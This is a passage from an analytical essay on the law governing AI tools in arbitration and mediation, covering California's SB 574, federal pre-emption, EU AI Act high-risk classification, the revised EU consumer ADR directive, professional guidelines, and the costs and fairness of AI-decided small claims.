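Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 574 on September 30, 2026, after the Assembly passed it 75 to 0. The signed text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), adds a section on arbitrators to the state's Code of Civil Procedure. Arbitrators may not "delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. Before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record, they must tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. The law applies from January 1, 2027, according to Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026).

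The earlier text that the Senate passed in January also directed arbitrators to avoid giving AI any task that could influence a decision, and not to assume that a source exists if the tool can't cite it in a way that someone can check. It made the arbitrator responsible for every part of the award. None of these three clauses is in the signed text, and the successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that legislators struck out the one on responsibility. GovBuddy's summary is wrong to still list that clause.

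The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July hearing analysis, *SB 574* (2026), treats the prohibitions as mostly different ways of saying "delegate". On that view, removing some of them changed little. But the clause about influence mattered to the American Arbitration Association, which opposed the bill unless amended. A summary of the evidence can influence a decision, so the clause would have covered even the early steps of the AI Arbitrator. In *AI in ADR*, Puri (2026), a former California judge, thought the earlier text would make the tool "virtually unusable" in the state, and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) reached the same conclusion.

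Under the signed text, the tool's future in California depends on what "delegate" means. On a strict reading, an arbitrator delegates part of the decision if software picks out the issues and proposes an answer to each, even if a person then edits the answers. The words "any part" support this reading. On a looser reading, an arbitrator delegates only by adopting the answers without forming an opinion. The Association can now argue for the looser reading, which fits its view that the human arbitrator decides.

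The rule covers only generative AI, which the law defines as systems that can produce synthetic content such as text or images. Tamura's trained model for Japanese complaints outputs only a probability, so an arbitrator who simply followed a forecast like that would probably not break the rule. The ban applies to the arbitrator, not to the institution that supplies the software. The new section on arbitrators contains no confidentiality rule, although the same law forbids lawyers from entering confidential information into AI systems that outsiders can access. The section also sets no limits on mediators' use of AI.

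The law sets no penalty for arbitrators who break the rule, and it leaves open whether a court can cancel the resulting award. A losing party would probably argue that the arbitrator exceeded his powers, and would have the same difficulty with proof as LaPaglia did against Valve.

Another part of the law may help people in mediation. California's State Bar, which regulates lawyers, is setting up a voluntary programme to certify mediators, arbitrators and the firms that employ them. The Bar, or an organisation it approves, must now investigate complaints that a certified provider broke the ethical standards. If one side in a mediation had no lawyer, the investigators can demand records that mediation confidentiality would otherwise protect, and the Bar may publish the name of a provider that broke the rules. This would help someone like the laptop customer, but providers can choose not to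 join the programme. It also relies on general ethical standards for mediators, and the law adds nothing to them about AI.

### Would federal law override the ban?

Federal law prevails when a state law conflicts with it, a rule called pre-emption. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements. If two Californian builders sign a contract that names the AI Arbitrator, the loser in a dispute could ask a court to cancel the award because the arbitrator delegated part of the decision. The winner would argue that both companies chose this procedure and that the federal Act requires the court to respect their choice. SB 574 has no exception for parties who agree to use AI, so it conflicts with the federal Act in such a case.

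Law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government in February that a state ban on all AI in arbitration risks being pre-empted by federal law. The US Supreme Court does not let states interfere with the "fundamental attributes of arbitration". Horton could imagine a narrower state law that banned only fully automated arbitration, or allowed it if it was fair and transparent.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026) found no conflict with federal law, because the bill gives guidelines on AI and does not affect which claims people can arbitrate. This one-sentence argument hardly answers the two builders. The analysis also notes that federal law overrides state rules that treat arbitration agreements worse than other contracts. A challenger could use this point, since the final law bans delegation by arbitrators but leaves judges to a standard that the state's Judicial Council will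 revise. Legislators dropped a proposal to make judges disclose their use of AI. In January, Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026) had already described a state's authority to enact this part of the bill as doubtful.

California's best reply may be that a neutral person is a fundamental attribute of arbitration, so the ban protects what people agree to when they choose it. The Supreme Court has described arbitration as a process before a neutral third party, but it did so before anyone had to consider whether that party could be software.

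The disclosure rule looks safer than the ban on delegation, which may prevent the two builders from getting the procedure they chose. People can still carry out an agreement when the parties must be told about outside information.

### What the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the tool before anyone uses it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 8 covers the administration of justice, including some AI in alternative dispute resolution. Providers may sell high-risk systems if they meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. These requirements were postponed and will apply from December 2, 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

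The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, explains which tools fall under point 8. In arbitration or mediation, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. An ADR body must be the intended user, in a procedure whose outcome has legal effects for at least one party. The system must also be meant to help that body interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. The Commission takes these conditions from the Act's recital 61, an explanatory note, because point 8 is so short.

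Most of the Commission's examples concern courts, but it applies the same reasoning to ADR bodies. The table shows how that reasoning applies to tools like those in earlier sections.

| Tool | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts an arbitration award from the parties' documents | High-risk |
| Suggests to an arbitrator how precedents apply to the case | High-risk |
| Improves the style of an award that a person has written | Exempt |
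| Transcribes hearings or assigns cases by workload | Outside point 8 |
| Simulates an award for one party's lawyers | Outside point 8 |
| Proposes a settlement that both sides may refuse | Outside point 8 |

In the EU, human review does not take a tool out of the high-risk class, because the classification depends on the purpose for which the provider offers it. California's rule depends instead on how much the arbitrator leaves to the software. The Commission also assesses linked components together, so a company can't avoid the duties by selling a summariser, an issue analyser and a drafter as three separate products. The AI Arbitrator would almost certainly count as high-risk if the Association offered it for binding arbitration in the EU.

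Some tools are not classed as high-risk because they do only a limited job. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists four exemptions: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has finished, detecting patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, and preparing for an assessment. For example, software may compare a judge's finished draft with the case file and point out factual questions that the draft ignores, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. The same model would be high-risk if it wrote the first draft. This gives developers a reason to build tools that check a person's decision, which also avoids the anchoring problem.

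The laptop customer again gets no help, because the LLM proposed a settlement that the customer was free to refuse. The Commission reasons that a procedure ending in a voluntary agreement has no legal effects for the parties. That is true of the proposal, but by accepting it the customer signed away a right worth €450, and the retailer can hold the customer to the agreement. The Commission acknowledges that EU law lets parties ask a court or another authority to make a mediated agreement enforceable. It says that legal effects need checking case by case under national law, so some mediation tools may be covered in some countries. The Act separately requires chatbots to make clear that people are dealing with AI, but the customer would not have learned about the free repair from that.

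It is also unclear whether a marketplace's own refund procedure counts as ADR. The draft mentions arbitration institutions, mediation centres, labour conciliators, equality bodies and professional regulators as possible ADR bodies, but not companies such as eBay that decide their own users' complaints.

### A person on request

The EU's rules for consumer disputes address the customer's problem more directly. After closing its complaints platform, the EU revised its consumer ADR law through the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025). When an ADR body uses automated means to decide whether to take a case or how it should end, it must tell the parties, and they can ask for a human review of the outcome. *EU*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, adds that the parties must be told beforehand and that the reviewer must be a competent person from the ADR body. The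 new rules apply from September 20, 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*.

These safeguards also cover software that is not AI. For example, a fixed rule that closes every complaint after two missed appointments determines whether the ADR body deals with the dispute, so a buyer who misses both because they work nights could ask a person to review the closure. The safeguards don't cover purely administrative tasks, so ADR bodies may be tempted to describe such a rule as scheduling.

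A proposed refund of €200 would probably count as a decision about the outcome, since the law covers bodies that only propose solutions. But the retailer's mediation service may not be on the official list of ADR bodies. Even if it is, the customer has to suspect a problem and ask. As in the Texas pilot, many people will probably miss the notice. A reviewer who starts from the software's €200 may also choose an amount close to it.

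The directive does address one cause of the old platform's failure, traders who never replied. Bird & Bird describes a new duty for traders to respond when a consumer proposes ADR, though they can still refuse to take part. The duty has exceptions, for instance where taking part is already compulsory.

### What the professional guidelines require

Professional bodies have written their own rules. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) published guidelines on AI in arbitration in 2024, and the London-based Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb) followed in 2025. The American Arbitration Association published standards for AI in dispute resolution in 2025 and has separate guidance for its arbitrators. The International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) and Katsh's centre, the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution (NCTDR), issued joint standards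 for ODR in 2022.

| Duty | SVAMC | CIArb | American Arbitration Association | ICODR and NCTDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Decided case by case | Arbitrators encouraged to consult the parties | Tell the parties which tools are in use | Reveal the sources of data that influence an AI decision |
| Consent | No general requirement | Arbitrator should not use a tool if the parties disagree about it | Both sides must opt in to the AI Arbitrator | Explain risks, costs and enforceability in advance |
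| Verification | Don't assume that uncheckable sources exist | Arbitrator checks the output independently | Check output against trusted sources | Platforms open to audit, with human checks for bias |
| Confidentiality | Vet a tool before giving it confidential material | Weigh the risk before using a tool | Privacy and security is one of six areas in the standards | Publish who sees the data and what they use it for |
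| Responsibility | Arbitrator may not delegate the decision | Arbitrator answers for the whole award | Arbitrator must exercise independent judgment | Provider accountable to the people it serves |

The arbitration guidelines all require a person to decide, and differ mainly on how much the parties should be told. SVAMC does not require routine disclosure, and there is a good argument for this, because nobody expects arbitrators to announce that they used a search engine or a spellchecker. But as tools improve, they will produce fewer false citations that could alert the parties, and disclosure may become the only way to learn that AI analysed the evidence. CIArb's approach to consent is the most protective because it gives the parties a say after the dispute has begun, when they know what is at stake.

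California's legislators considered several clauses that closely follow the wording of the SVAMC and CIArb guidelines. The rule on information from outside the record, for example, is almost the same as SVAMC's. Wording that began as voluntary advice for arbitrators is now state law, though it still carries no penalty.

The ICODR and NCTDR standards apply mainly to the provider, Lodder's fifth party, rather than to the arbitrator. They are the only ones in the table that would clearly apply to the mediation service in the laptop dispute, and an audit might well show that its LLM regularly leaves out the right to a repair. But the standards are voluntary, and a company that expects a bad audit has little reason to adopt them.

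The American Arbitration Association's standards set separate duties for administrators, arbitrators and mediators, and lawyers, so they cover the institution itself. The Association wrote those standards, sells the tool and administers the cases. These roles don't make the standards weak, but an outside body would be a more convincing judge of whether the Association has kept to them.

### No reasons, repeat customers and standard terms

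An arbitrator usually gives written reasons, and the false citations in Osman's case came to light because the arbitrator had to write some. In mediation, the parties agree on a figure without written reasons from the mediator, and confidentiality rules normally prevent anyone from using what was said during the process. These rules let people speak freely without the other side quoting them in court, but they also protect a mediation service from questions about how it arrived at €200.

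Software could make mediation easier to check, since a service can store every message and proposal. A reviewer could search a thousand laptop disputes in minutes for mentions of the right to a repair. California's exception for people without lawyers shows that a legislature can open such records to an investigator without making them public. However, that exception requires a complaint, and few people complain about a settlement they believe was fair.

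Who pays for the software matters because the retailer may bring the service thousands of disputes, while each customer brings one. Bloomberg Government reports that workers' lawyers already think employment arbitration favours employers and fear that AI will add to this. A service can favour its big clients without intending to. For example, if it tests two versions of its LLM and keeps the one that gets more of them to renew their contracts, it may end up with the version that proposes smaller refunds.

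Suppose a retailer has 3,000 disputes a year, and the software proposes that it pay €30 less, on average, than a small shop would in the same disputes. The retailer saves about €90,000 a year. No customer can see this in a single case. If proposals typically vary by about €200 from one dispute to the next, a researcher would need roughly 700 disputes with big retailers and 700 comparable ones with small shops to detect the difference reliably, and only the service has that many. A rule requiring providers to report average proposals for businesses that use the service repeatedly and for others would cost little, since their databases already contain the figures. Someone would still have to check that the two groups of disputes were comparable.

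Consent is a weak protection when it comes from standard terms that few buyers read, and even a careful reader may have little choice. In its letter supporting SB 574, the campaign group Oakland Privacy wrote that people in a lawsuit are under "some level of relative coercion". The group was writing about their personal data, but the point also applies to settlements, since someone who needs a working laptop by Monday may agree to almost any procedure.

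The pre-emption argument makes this worse. If federal law protects the builders' agreement to use AI, it may also protect a clause in which an American retailer chooses the AI arbitrator. A court could still refuse to enforce an unconscionable clause, but the customer would have to go to court to get that ruling.

### Must a person decide every small claim?

The case for requiring a human decision is strongest in arbitration, where courts rarely correct mistakes. A person who decides a case can explain the decision, lose future appointments because of it, and depart from a rule that produces an absurd result. Institutions that rely on software may also cut the number of people who know how to do the work, leaving nobody to notice the software's mistakes.

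The argument against such a rule is that it may leave people who have small claims without any procedure. At $300 an hour, twenty minutes of an arbitrator's time costs $100, the full price of the cracked camera. If software can decide such a claim for $2, and one person in ten then asks for a twenty-minute human review, the average cost is $12 per claim, compared with more than $100 if a person decides every claim. A platform might offer the software procedure free, but would probably not offer one in which a person decides every claim.

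Review on request also has a weakness that averages don't show. Suppose the software gets ten claims in a hundred wrong, but only three of the ten people affected ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects all three. Seven wrong results remain, about as many as a human arbitrator might produce. But those seven people didn't know they had lost something, and many of them probably read the language poorly or have never dealt with a legal procedure. A human arbitrator's mistakes would probably fall less heavily on such people.

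Binding only the trader, as some European consumer schemes already do according to the Commission's draft, would reduce this unfairness. Software could decide the claim, and the retailer would have to accept the result, while the customer could reject it and go to a person or a court. A retailer with 3,000 disputes a year can tolerate random mistakes because they roughly cancel out, but a customer with one dispute can't. Retailers would object, with some reason, that systematic mistakes don't cancel out and that dishonest customers would learn what to write.

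Such a scheme would have let the laptop customer turn down the €200, but the customer could already do that and accepted because the offer looked reasonable. The customer was not told about the free repair, and a service could easily give that information before asking anyone to give up a claim. Many mediators would hesitate to do this, since telling one side about its rights can look like taking that side. A service could largely avoid that objection by showing both parties the same short statement of the law, written by a person and checked by a regulator.
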